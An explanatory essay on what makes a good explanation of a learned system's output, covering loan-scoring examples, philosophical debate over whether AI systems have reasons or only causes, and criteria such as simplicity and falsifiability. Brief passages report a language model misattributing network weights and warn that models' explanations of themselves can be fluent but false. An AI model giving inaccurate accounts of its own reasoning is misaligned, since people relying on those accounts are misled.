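# Explaining why a learned system produced an output: what counts as a good explanation, and in whose terms

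## What are we asking when we ask why a learned system produced an output?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most of what people now call AI fits this description, and most of it consists of neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots or programs that sort medical scans. Developers can run such a network, copy it and measure how often it is right, but they often cannot say why it gave a particular output. This matters to a borrower whom a lender has turned down, a doctor deciding whether to trust an automated diagnosis, and researchers who want to predict what a system will do next. The question itself is also unclear, because "why?" can mean several different things.

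### Where the numbers come from

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A photograph goes in as brightness values, and a sentence goes in as codes for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons, after the brain cells they loosely resemble. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. One common rule turns any negative total into zero. The weights are the same for every input, but the numbers the neurons compute, called activations, change with each input.

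According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. The network learns this in training, without anyone instructing it to look for edges. Training starts from weights that are close to random. Developers feed in an example, measure how far the output falls from the one they wanted, and use an algorithm to shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with more examples, which number in the billions or trillions for a large language model. This first, general stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This is how a language model gets its behaviour as an assistant. Post-training can be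 extensive. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Kimi blog as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with far more computing power devoted to that stage.

Programmers write code for a neural network, but the code only sets up the layers and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about the objects. Someone could understand every line of the code and still not know how the network tells a cat from a dog. Nobody planned how it would do this. Such networks are grown, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

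### One refusal, four answers

Suppose that a lender has trained a very small system on its past loans, and that training has settled on this formula:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for each 10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant who earns 35,000 and has missed two payments scores 7 − 6 = 1. The lender refuses her, and she asks why. In neural network terms, this scoring system is a single neuron with two inputs. Its weights are 2 and −3, and its activation for this applicant is 1.

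Someone at the lender could reply with the whole computation. Her income added 7 points, her missed payments took away 6, and the total is 3 points short of the pass mark.

A colleague might prefer to tell her what would have reversed the decision. With one missed payment, she would have scored 7 − 3 = 4 and got the loan. She would also have got it with an income of 50,000, since 10 − 6 is also 4. Both statements are true, and the formula does not settle which of them to give her. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work in the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and treats such questions as asking why one thing happened instead of another. The formula can explain why she was refused instead of approved, but not why she was refused instead of offered a smaller loan, because it produces only a score. *Causal Explanations from the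 Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related distinction between asking why a model gave a decision and asking why, for the same input, it did not give another. It answers both questions for networks built only from weighted sums and the rule that turns negative numbers into zero.

The applicant may go on to ask why a missed payment costs 3 points and not 1. Now the answer lies outside the formula, in the lender's records. Past borrowers with missed payments failed to repay more often, and training turned that pattern into a weight of −3. Other records would have produced another weight. (Researchers call the work of estimating how much particular examples contributed data attribution.)

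Finally, she may ask whether missed payments ought to count against her at all. That depends on whether missed payments are good evidence that a borrower will default. They might not be, even if the records completely account for the −3. Perhaps most of the records date from a recession, when people who missed payments had usually lost their jobs, and in ordinary years people mostly just forget. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes much the same distinction using a loan-risk system. Saying what the system does means specifying the risk value it gives for each combination of income, date of birth and address, while saying why means showing that this mapping matches a real regularity in the world. Philosophers would say the applicant is now asking for a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of a conclusion whether or not anyone acted on it.

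None of these replies is the real explanation that the others approximate. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) reports the view that a good explanation depends on the question, separates "why" from "why should", and proposes that an explanation succeeds when the asker can no longer keep asking why. Someone given only the arithmetic can still ask why. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* cites, instead divides "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because designers wanted them so. A learned weight fits neither case neatly, because the lender adopted its system for a purpose but nobody chose the value −3 for one.

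Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that there is no uniquely correct way to divide a network into parts, and that a division useful for controlling its outputs may be less useful for detecting deception. Some answers are still false. The lender could not truthfully tell the applicant that her address had lowered her score, because the formula does not use her address.

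### Every number and no understanding

The arithmetic was a useful reply because it was short. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to the announcement on the Kimi site. Much of the network consists of 896 blocks, called experts, of which 16 are active at a time. The model still uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, by the count in 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how Moonshot trained the model, and a single copy of the weights fills about 5.56 terabytes. The weights are not secret, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the successor's weights were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

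Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication per token. A person checking one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to follow K3 through a single token, and a page of text contains several hundred tokens.

A full computational trace, which records all of these steps, correctly answers why the output came out as it did, but no one can use that answer. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) accept that a trace is a valid explanation of a network's mechanism, because it concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it, follows the causal chain without a gap, and makes predictions that a test could refute. They deny that it is a good explanation, which also needs virtues such as simplicity. Their companion paper borrows three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves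 it, and the physical or numerical implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know almost everything about a network's implementation, and know it more precisely than physicists or biologists know the systems they study. Knowing the implementation does not imply knowing the goal or the algorithm.

Length is not the only obstacle. A neuron's effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with its activation, and the number of routes through the layers grows exponentially with depth. If a network has ten neurons in each layer, there are a hundred routes through two layers and ten billion through ten. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty. According to the paper, researchers usually describe layers one at a time or in adjacent pairs, which leaves open how the steps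 combine over the whole depth to drive the output, and a full account has so far been intractable.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested, on a small scale, whether another machine could do the reading. A language model received the weights of small image networks and had to work out what the networks did. By its own reports, it looked closely at the layers near the input and output and sampled the middle thinly. In one session it traced the evidence for only 7 of 77 channels, which are groups of related activations. Conclusions from such partial tracing had mixed success. In one case the model quoted real weight values but attached them to the wrong channels. In another it linked a green feature to output number 4 and called that output "frog", because it assumed the network sorted animals. The network actually sorted satellite images, and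 output 4 meant trees. The weights contained the link between green and output 4, but not the meaning of output 4. One language model's failures do not prove that no machine could succeed, but these networks were tiny next to K3.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that there is a short description of a trained network that everyone has missed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into books. A network that plays Go well, or recognises thousands of kinds of object, has learned about a complicated world, and they see no reason to expect that what it learned will fit into a few rules. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and that people cannot read even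 the smaller versions. In their view, a brain also differs from a gas, where temperature and pressure can stand in for the positions of countless atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and the units of a brain may not be.

This is a good argument against a short description of everything a network can do, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one output. An explanation of why a network labelled a photograph a cat need not include anything the network has learned about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording were also writing in 2019, before most of the experiments on the insides of language models, and they left open the possibility of an "intermediate language" in which people might one day describe how trained networks work.

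### Explaining to whom, and explaining what

How short an explanation must be and what vocabulary it should use depend partly on who wants it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes explainability from interpretability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially users and people affected by a decision. It is usually nontechnical, as when a patient wants to know why the system diagnosed a particular disease. Interpretability, in the narrower sense, is explanation for theorists, who want to know how a model learns or how it encodes facts about the world. It may cover only patterns of input and output, which Chalmers calls behavioural interpretability, or examine the internal mechanisms, which is mechanistic interpretability.

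An applicant who was refused a loan can use the information that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. That information is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how the formula will treat a new group of borrowers. A diagram of the mechanism in a large network might satisfy the researcher without helping the applicant.

An explanation may be about a model or about the system it is part of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A filter may block a reply that the model produced. A wrong answer about today's news may come from a web page that the system fetched, and an odd tone may come from instructions that the developer put in the prompt before the user typed anything.

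Even without such additions, a language model only gives a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling procedure outside the network picks one. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, and the system draws at random in those proportions. About three runs in ten will produce "no". A perfect account of the network would explain the 0.3, but not why this user saw "no" rather than "yes", which depended on the draw. Likewise, training produced the 2 and the −3 in the lender's system, but suppose a manager picked the pass mark. If the manager had picked 1, the applicant would have got her loan with the same score.

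Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this is a limitation because the model acts in the world as part of a larger system. They expect explanations of the model alone to be inadequate when a system runs it in long loops, gives it tools, or has several models work together.

Any proposed explanation of an output raises three questions. The first is by what standards it is better than its rivals, and how anyone could check it against what the system did. The second is whose terms it should use, and whether people can state it with concepts they already have or only with distinctions that the network formed in training and that may have no name. The third is how much it must include from outside the network's internal workings, such as the loan records behind a weight of −3, or the fact that output 4 meant trees.

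## Does a learned system have reasons, or only causes?

A lender who says "we refused you because of two missed payments" may mean that the missed payments lowered the applicant's score, as cold lowers a thermometer's reading. The lender may instead mean that the system considered missed payments a reason not to lend, as a loan officer might. The scoring formula shows that the first is true. Whether the second could be true of any learned system depends on what a reason is, which philosophers of action have debated since the mid-twentieth century.

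### John gives blood

John suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. A donation van visits his university every month, and he knows that the blood service tests donations and tells donors if it finds an infection. He could ask his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered, so he gives blood.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this case to separate motivating from normative reasons. John was motivated to donate because he wanted to know whether he had the disease and believed that donating would tell him. The free test is a normative reason to donate, but the risk to a patient who might receive his blood is a normative reason not to. Since his doctor could run the same test without that risk, John has most reason to go to the doctor.

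Some philosophers divide the motivating side further. Maria Alvarez, whom *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes, would separate the fact that John believes the service will test his blood from the fact that it will. The first explains why he donated, so it is an explanatory reason. The second is his motivating reason, because it is what he had in mind when he donated. If the service had stopped testing for this disease without his knowing, his belief would still explain the donation, but nothing about the service would have counted in favour of it. *Making AI Intelligible* notes that philosophers still dispute how to characterise each kind of reason, and asks whether explanations of AI should follow the explanatory or the motivating kind.

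Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. For Davidson, such a reason pairs a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone can have several such pairs at once. If John also wanted to impress a friend who was giving blood, that would make sense of the donation just as well. Saying that he donated because of the friend, not the test, identifies which pair caused him to do it.

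Davidson later pointed out, however, that a want and a belief can cause what someone does without being their reason for doing it. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he did not let go for that reason.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The agent can reject the question by replying "I didn't know I was doing that". An agent who accepts it must say what seemed good about the action, and may then be asked "why?" again. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having one, we do not yet understand him. Davidson agreed that a reason shows what the agent saw in an action, but added that it must also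 be a cause. Other philosophers, who hold an interpretative view of reasons, think a reason explains an action mainly by showing what the agent saw in it.

### Treating a network as an agent

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks that we can explain machine decisions much as we explain human actions. Machines such as networks that score prisoners for parole take over officials' work, and an official's stated beliefs and aims are usually enough for people to judge a decision. We can explain why town councillors banned tall buildings by saying that they wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so, without scanning their brains. Brains are also at least as hard to interpret as networks, so Zerilli sees no reason to demand more from explanations of machine decisions unless something peculiar to the machine requires it.

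A network has no stated beliefs or aims, so Zerilli borrows Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. A chess player who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will play one of its few best moves, with far less work than tracing the electronics would take.

The same kind of explanation can work for a parole network with 80 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. Its inputs serve as beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it learned in training serve as standing beliefs. In one deliberately crude example, a prisoner is high risk if the offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale and the prisoner is over 21, and low risk otherwise. An 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 is therefore rated low risk. The "desire" amounts only to assigning risk scores. The explanation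 requires only that something in the network play the role in prediction that a belief plays for a person. Zerilli does not hold that the network literally believes anything.

On this view, an explanation must be short and understandable, and it must predict what the system will do with other inputs at least as well as officials' explanations predict their decisions. It may idealise the network's internal steps to any degree.

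One of Zerilli's examples raises a difficulty for that last allowance. Suppose a tool linked a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing to high criminality. Knowing those "beliefs" would be enough to challenge the score in law. But suppose that heritage and postcode go together for nearly every prisoner. A rule that mentions heritage will then predict almost the same scores as a rule that mentions postcode, and a prisoner needs to know which one the tool used. Comparing each rule's predictions with the tool's scores can settle this only if there are cases in which heritage and postcode diverge.

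*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies another weakness in the comparison with officials. People who give a reason then regulate their behaviour to fit it. A councillor who has cited the parks will face awkward questions if she later votes for a tower beside one, so she has a motive to vote against it. Her stated reason is evidence about her future votes, even if it was a poor record of what moved her the first time. An explanation tool that describes a parole score does not change the network that produced it.

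### Herbert has to answer for it

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) approaches reason explanations through the question of who is to blame. In its example, a personnel manager named Herbert is to blame if he turns down an applicant named April because she is a Black woman. If a fully automated system ranks her last because of her race and gender, perhaps nobody is to blame, because no person excluded her. The people who built or bought the system may have had no way to foresee the discrimination. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

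Baum and colleagues would therefore often keep a human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision. That alone does not close the gap, because people are not to blame for what they could not have known. Herbert might be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her, if he could not have found out what lay behind the ranking. He needs an explanation of the ranking to be responsible for the discrimination too.

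People who use a system's recommendation to make a decision most need an explanation when they disagree with it. The recommendation can be the best one given the system's information, but terrible given what the person also knows. Suppose Herbert is hiring and rates April highly, but the system ranks her last because of a two-year gap in her CV. If he learns that the gap is the reason, he can take into account that she spent those years running a firm abroad, and overrule the ranking. A printout of the system's activations would give him nothing to weigh. Baum and colleagues hold that an explanation should give the person responsible for the decision considerations to weigh alongside their own, and they think reason explanations do this best.

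It is less clear that Herbert needs the gap to have been the system's *reason*. The causal statement "The gap lowered April's ranking" would serve him equally well. Herbert himself answers the normative question of whether the gap should count against her.

### Graff's dilemma

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Graff argues against the idea that tools for explaining black-box models show a model's reasons for its classifications.

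Babic and colleagues also criticise LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known tools. To explain why a model refused an applicant, LIME builds a simple weighted sum that would also have refused him, and reports the sum's weights as the explanation. The sum can match the model for similar applicants but not for others, as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it.

SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose Alice and Bob share a ride that costs 20 dollars, and riding alone would cost Alice 10 and Bob 15. If Alice is counted first, she adds 10 to the fare and Bob adds another 10. If Bob is counted first, he adds 15 and Alice adds 5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice's share is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.50 and Bob's is (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.50. SHAP treats the prediction as the fare and inputs such as income and missed payments as the passengers.

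Graff first considers whether such numbers give a model's reasons on causal and dispositional views, which hold that a motivating reason is a state that causes the agent's behaviour or disposes the agent to it. Motivating reasons also involve a normative attitude, in which the agent treats the consideration as favouring the act. That attitude was missing when the climber's hand slipped. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could ground such an attitude. In the lender's formula, for example, a weight of −3 makes missed payments lower the score. If a clerk mixed up two columns and fed shoe sizes into that input, they would lower the score by the same arithmetic, because nothing in the formula distinguishes a relevant consideration from a number entered by mistake.

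On the interpretative views, by contrast, a reason explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff draws two conditions from this. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and there must be grounds for assuming that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we would recognise. The applicant might ask why a missed payment matters to the system, or whether it matters if she was in hospital at the time. A SHAP value doesn't help answer either question. A data scientist could tell her that missed payments predict default, but that is the scientist's reason for liking the formula, which itself has no concern about default that the −3 could serve.

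The choice between "reason" and "cause" matters because "reason" raises expectations. A loan applicant told that a system weighed her missed payments may suppose that it could also have weighed her excuse. A doctor told that a system diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow on the scan may suppose that it would not have done so if the shadow had been an old scar. Graff warns that such false expectations can lead users to rely too much on a system, and recommends treating the outputs of explanation tools as causal explanations or something similar. A lender following this advice could still tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, which implies nothing about how the system sees her.

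A recent technical proposal could look like an answer to the causal half of the argument. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat single neurons as epistemic reasons, that is, reasons for believing something. They take a sample of images, give more weight to those that activate a neuron strongly, and see how this changes the odds that an image shows, say, a 3. The neuron's strength as a reason is then

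strength = ½ × ln(odds after ÷ odds before)

In their example, one neuron in a network that reads handwritten digits provides evidence of strength 2.36 that the digit is a 3. If one image in ten is a 3, the odds start at 1 to 9. Evidence of this strength multiplies them by about 112, which raises the probability of a 3 to roughly 93 per cent.

They also intervened on the network. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations sharply in the opposite direction while the network processed an image of that digit. For every digit except 1, the network misclassified the image every time. Making it output a chosen digit that was not in the image was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits.

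So these neurons carry evidence about the image, and changing them changes the answer. But carrying evidence is not enough for having a reason. Tree rings carry evidence about a tree's age, yet the tree has no reason to believe that it is old. The interventions show that the evidence is also a cause of the output, which Graff never denied. Hornischer and Leitgeb themselves describe having a reason for a proposition as a propositional attitude (a stance towards it, like believing or wanting), and their measurements do not show that a digit reader has this attitude.

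### Models that answer back

Graff's 2025 argument concerns classifications and the tools people use to explain them. Unlike the loan formula, a language model can respond to questions and objections about a decision. If the lender used a language model to decide the case and the applicant asked why missed payments matter, the model would answer. If she showed that her bank had lost both payments, it might reverse the refusal.

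That weakens both halves of the dilemma. On a dispositional view, taking something as a consideration may mostly mean being ready to drop it when it proves false, apply it to similar cases and weigh it against other things. A language model often does some of this, although a single weight can do none of it. On an interpretative view, the model at least offers answers to further why-questions, and post-training gives it aims that people recognise, such as being helpful. Graff's objection to that view still rests mostly on the word "accurately", since a model's statements about itself can be fluent and false.

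Zerilli's argument also needs revision here. It assumes that supervised networks are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives, so no one need doubt their good faith. But the paper, accepted in October 2020, was about networks that score and classify. When a model composes its own explanations, we need evidence of its good faith.

The point about self-regulation applies only partly to language models. A loan officer who accepted bank errors as an excuse on Monday would find it hard to reject them on Tuesday. Within a conversation, a language model's earlier answers can keep its later answers consistent because they are part of its input. But answering does not change the model's weights, so if an applicant opens a new conversation the next day, the earlier exchange has no effect unless the surrounding system stored what the model said.

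In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis of March 2026, Graff goes further and argues that no AI system that exists or may exist in the foreseeable future has moral reasons. Drawing on Wittgenstein, Graff argues that such systems do not share our "form of life", roughly the human practices and concerns within which moral talk makes sense. If that is right, it applies to language models as much as to classifiers, because it does not depend on how a system produces its output. But the argument covers only moral reasons. The fact that a step in a proof does not follow, or that a road is closed, could still be a consideration for something that shared very little of human life. Graff also extends the earlier conclusion about motivating reasons from classifiers to AI systems in general, where it is harder to defend. The case against reasons is convincing for a loan formula or a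 digit reader, but the question is open for language models. Evidence about whether the considerations these models cite drive their outputs would help settle it.

### Leaving the system's reasons out of it

Babic and colleagues think that the people affected by a decision don't need such evidence. They agree that a good explanation would supply motivating reasons, and that tools like LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide these but don't. They argue that people are owed a justification instead, and that a justification needs only normative reasons. If a model is reliable and people can justify its use, we may trust it without being able to explain it.

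Their examples show that trust and understanding don't always go together. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it. A simple, open algorithm for allocating organs, by contrast, might weigh all the right factors but then cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Patients would trust this algorithm less even though they understood it completely.

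Appeals in the American federal courts are a closer parallel. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what really led her to the decision. One exception, which Babic and colleagues mention, is when there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

In one example, an algorithm has ranked Tom, who is Black, 57th of 100 patients waiting for a kidney. Fifty of the patients are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and the algorithm has ranked them all below the other fifty, who are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. To decide whether Tom's place is justified, Babic and colleagues would have people ask how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it, compared with the others. They would hold that his race must never count. On those terms his place is very hard to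 defend. They allow that a justification might rest on the procedure instead, as when a fair lottery happens to give a lopsided result, though they doubt that a lottery is a proper way to hand out kidneys. Either way, people have to do the moral reasoning, which an automated tool can't do for them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises a related doubt based on the philosophy of explanation, arguing that the explanations that would serve people's reasons for wanting them are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems.

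Mathematics offers an unusually clean case. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in running time. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone who accepts the axioms and the checker has full reason to accept the result.

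The proof doesn't show why the system tried that construction rather than another. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These justify the same conclusion but can't be a record of how the system first reached it. How the system reached it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false.

Few outputs come with their justification in this way. A diagnosis doesn't, so a doctor who can't check it directly has to rely on the system's track record. That record is a good reason to trust the system in cases similar to those people have tested, but it is hard to say which cases are similar without knowing what the system responds to. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, recalls that Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down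 on the highway. Testers usually find such mistakes only when the system makes them.

Justifying an outcome can also require explaining it. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if doctors more often miss the signs of illness in Black patients. The hospital therefore has to find out why the imbalance arose. It might do this by comparing its measure of sickness with how patients fared, without examining a model's internal workings, but it would still be explaining the outcome to justify it.

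Buijsman mainly objects to the assumption that an accurate system leads to good decisions. In one experiment the paper reports, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from an 86 per cent accurate system, because when they disagreed with it they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, and put in less effort.

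These results count against relying on accuracy alone. They do not show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short of what appropriate reliance requires. Buijsman proposes instead that an opaque system may support a decision as long as the person who makes it can explain it without referring to the system's output. Herbert could let such a system point out applicants he had overlooked, provided that the reasons he gave April were his own.

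## What makes one explanation of an output better than another?

Researchers can't always tell a good explanation from a poor one, though Buijsman's view that current explanations fall short assumes that people can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams explained how a network performed the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several reasonable standards for choosing, but each gives odd results when used alone.

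### Why one standard is not enough

An explanation should be true, but many true statements explain very little. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, point out that telling a borrower "the algorithm said no" is like telling a child "because I said so". They list five answers to the question "Why is that car red?": it reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres, someone painted it red, no one painted it blue, red is the owner's favourite colour, or the dealer had no other colours. All five could be true of the same car, but the first suits a physics lesson and the third suits a workshop with an order to turn red cars blue.

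A complete explanation includes everything that contributed to the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows how much an incomplete explanation can miss. Rudin's example uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's label. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. A fully complete explanation, however, would be the entire computational trace, which is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.

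A simple explanation can leave out too much. If a lender refuses 80 of every 100 applicants, "it refuses everyone" is a very simple account of its system and is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about every applicant the lender accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

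An explanation is intelligible if its audience can follow it, but people can follow an explanation and still not understand the system. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez reports an experiment in which some participants learned only what would have changed a system's advice. They did no better than people with no explanation at identifying the deciding factor or predicting the advice in new situations. Participants who saw the system's rules were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting the advice. Páez therefore judges understanding by what people can do with it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) also define understanding in terms of abilities.

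An explanation should also be useful for further inquiry, a quality Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness. They measure it by how probable the explanation makes observations collected after it was proposed. But accurate prediction isn't enough to explain a network, since a copy of the network would predict all its future outputs perfectly without explaining any of them.

The last standard comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. If someone can change a part of it without spoiling its fit to the facts, that part was not doing any work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

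score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the observations. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose a rule predicts each of a lender's decisions with a probability of 0.95. Each correct prediction lowers the first term of the score by about 0.07 bits (the units of computer storage), and each wrong one lowers it by 4.3 bits. Someone then adds an exception for applicants whose surname begins with Q, which takes 20 bits to write and corrects one wrong prediction. The exception raises the first term by about 4 bits but adds 20 bits of length, so deleting it would raise the score. If it corrected ten wrong predictions, it would raise the first term by about 42 bits and be worth keeping.

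The hard-to-vary test compares an explanation only with slightly different versions of it. Two quite different explanations can both pass, so the test might not have settled the disagreement between the two teams.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these standards in two stages. They first ask whether something is a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, then compare the valid ones using what they call explanatory virtues.

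A valid explanation meets four conditions, all of which the full computational trace satisfies:

- It is *model-level*, which means that it concerns the network and not, for example, the random draw that picks a language model's next token.
- It is *ontic*, which means that it refers to things that really exist inside the network. The weights in a LIME explanation fail this condition, because they belong to the simple sum that LIME builds.
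- It is *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it follows an unbroken chain of steps from cause to output. A correlation is not enough, however strong it is.
- It is *falsifiable*, which means that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong, for example that switching off certain neurons will change the answer.

The virtues of a good explanation come from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They include accuracy, freedom from contradiction, accounting for many observations together, and appealing to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between valid explanations.

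Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not merely as conveniences. This is easiest to accept for fruitfulness, since a false account of a mechanism will usually make a wrong prediction sooner or later. It is harder to accept for simplicity, because if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a trained network may have no short description, the simpler of two accounts of the whole network may just leave more out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say nobody has yet settled on a suitable measure of simplicity for interpretability.

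One method of explanation is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few components from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label the components, perhaps as "French text" or "a question". These explanations are easy to test, because researchers can put the rewritten activations back into the network and see how well it still performs. Researchers also have to use the same dictionary for every activation in a layer, so they can't invent new components for each case.

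These explanations may be too easy to vary. Some components help reproduce the network's activations, but altering them would barely change its output. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary, or allow more components to be active at once, without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the method highly for falsifiability, moderately for describing a causal mechanism and being hard to vary, and poorly for appealing to general laws. One variant improves on the method by measuring simplicity by the length of the whole description instead of the number of active components. This stops the tool from needlessly splitting one component into several narrower ones and gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

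They are more hopeful about Compact Proofs, a method for grading explanations produced by other methods. Researchers use the explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Without an explanation, they could prove this only by running the network on every possible input. A good explanation lets them prove nearly as high a share with much less computation, so the method tests accuracy and simplicity together. In 2025, nobody knew how to make it give informative results for much larger models.

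### Who is asking

The framework suits researchers who want to know a network's mechanism. Other people have different questions, which Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* sorts by Marr's three levels. The computational level covers *what* a system does and *why*, the algorithmic level covers *how* it does it, and the implementation level covers *where* in the system this happens.

In a bank, the clerk who types in loan applications mostly needs to know what the system does, such as which date format it requires and which number to pass on. The applicant, the regulator and the manager who decides on the loan want to know why the system produced its output. Zednik takes this to be a question about the facts that the numbers represent, such as a low income or a foreign place of birth. Developers need to know how the system works so that they can change it, and sometimes where in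 the hardware the processing happens. After a fatal crash, for example, investigators might have to recover the data that a self-driving car's hardware was processing.

To answer a why-question in this sense, people often have to look at the world around a network as well as inside it. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. A full list of which photographs got which label would have shown what the network did, but someone had to notice the weather in the photographs to learn that the network was sorting by it.

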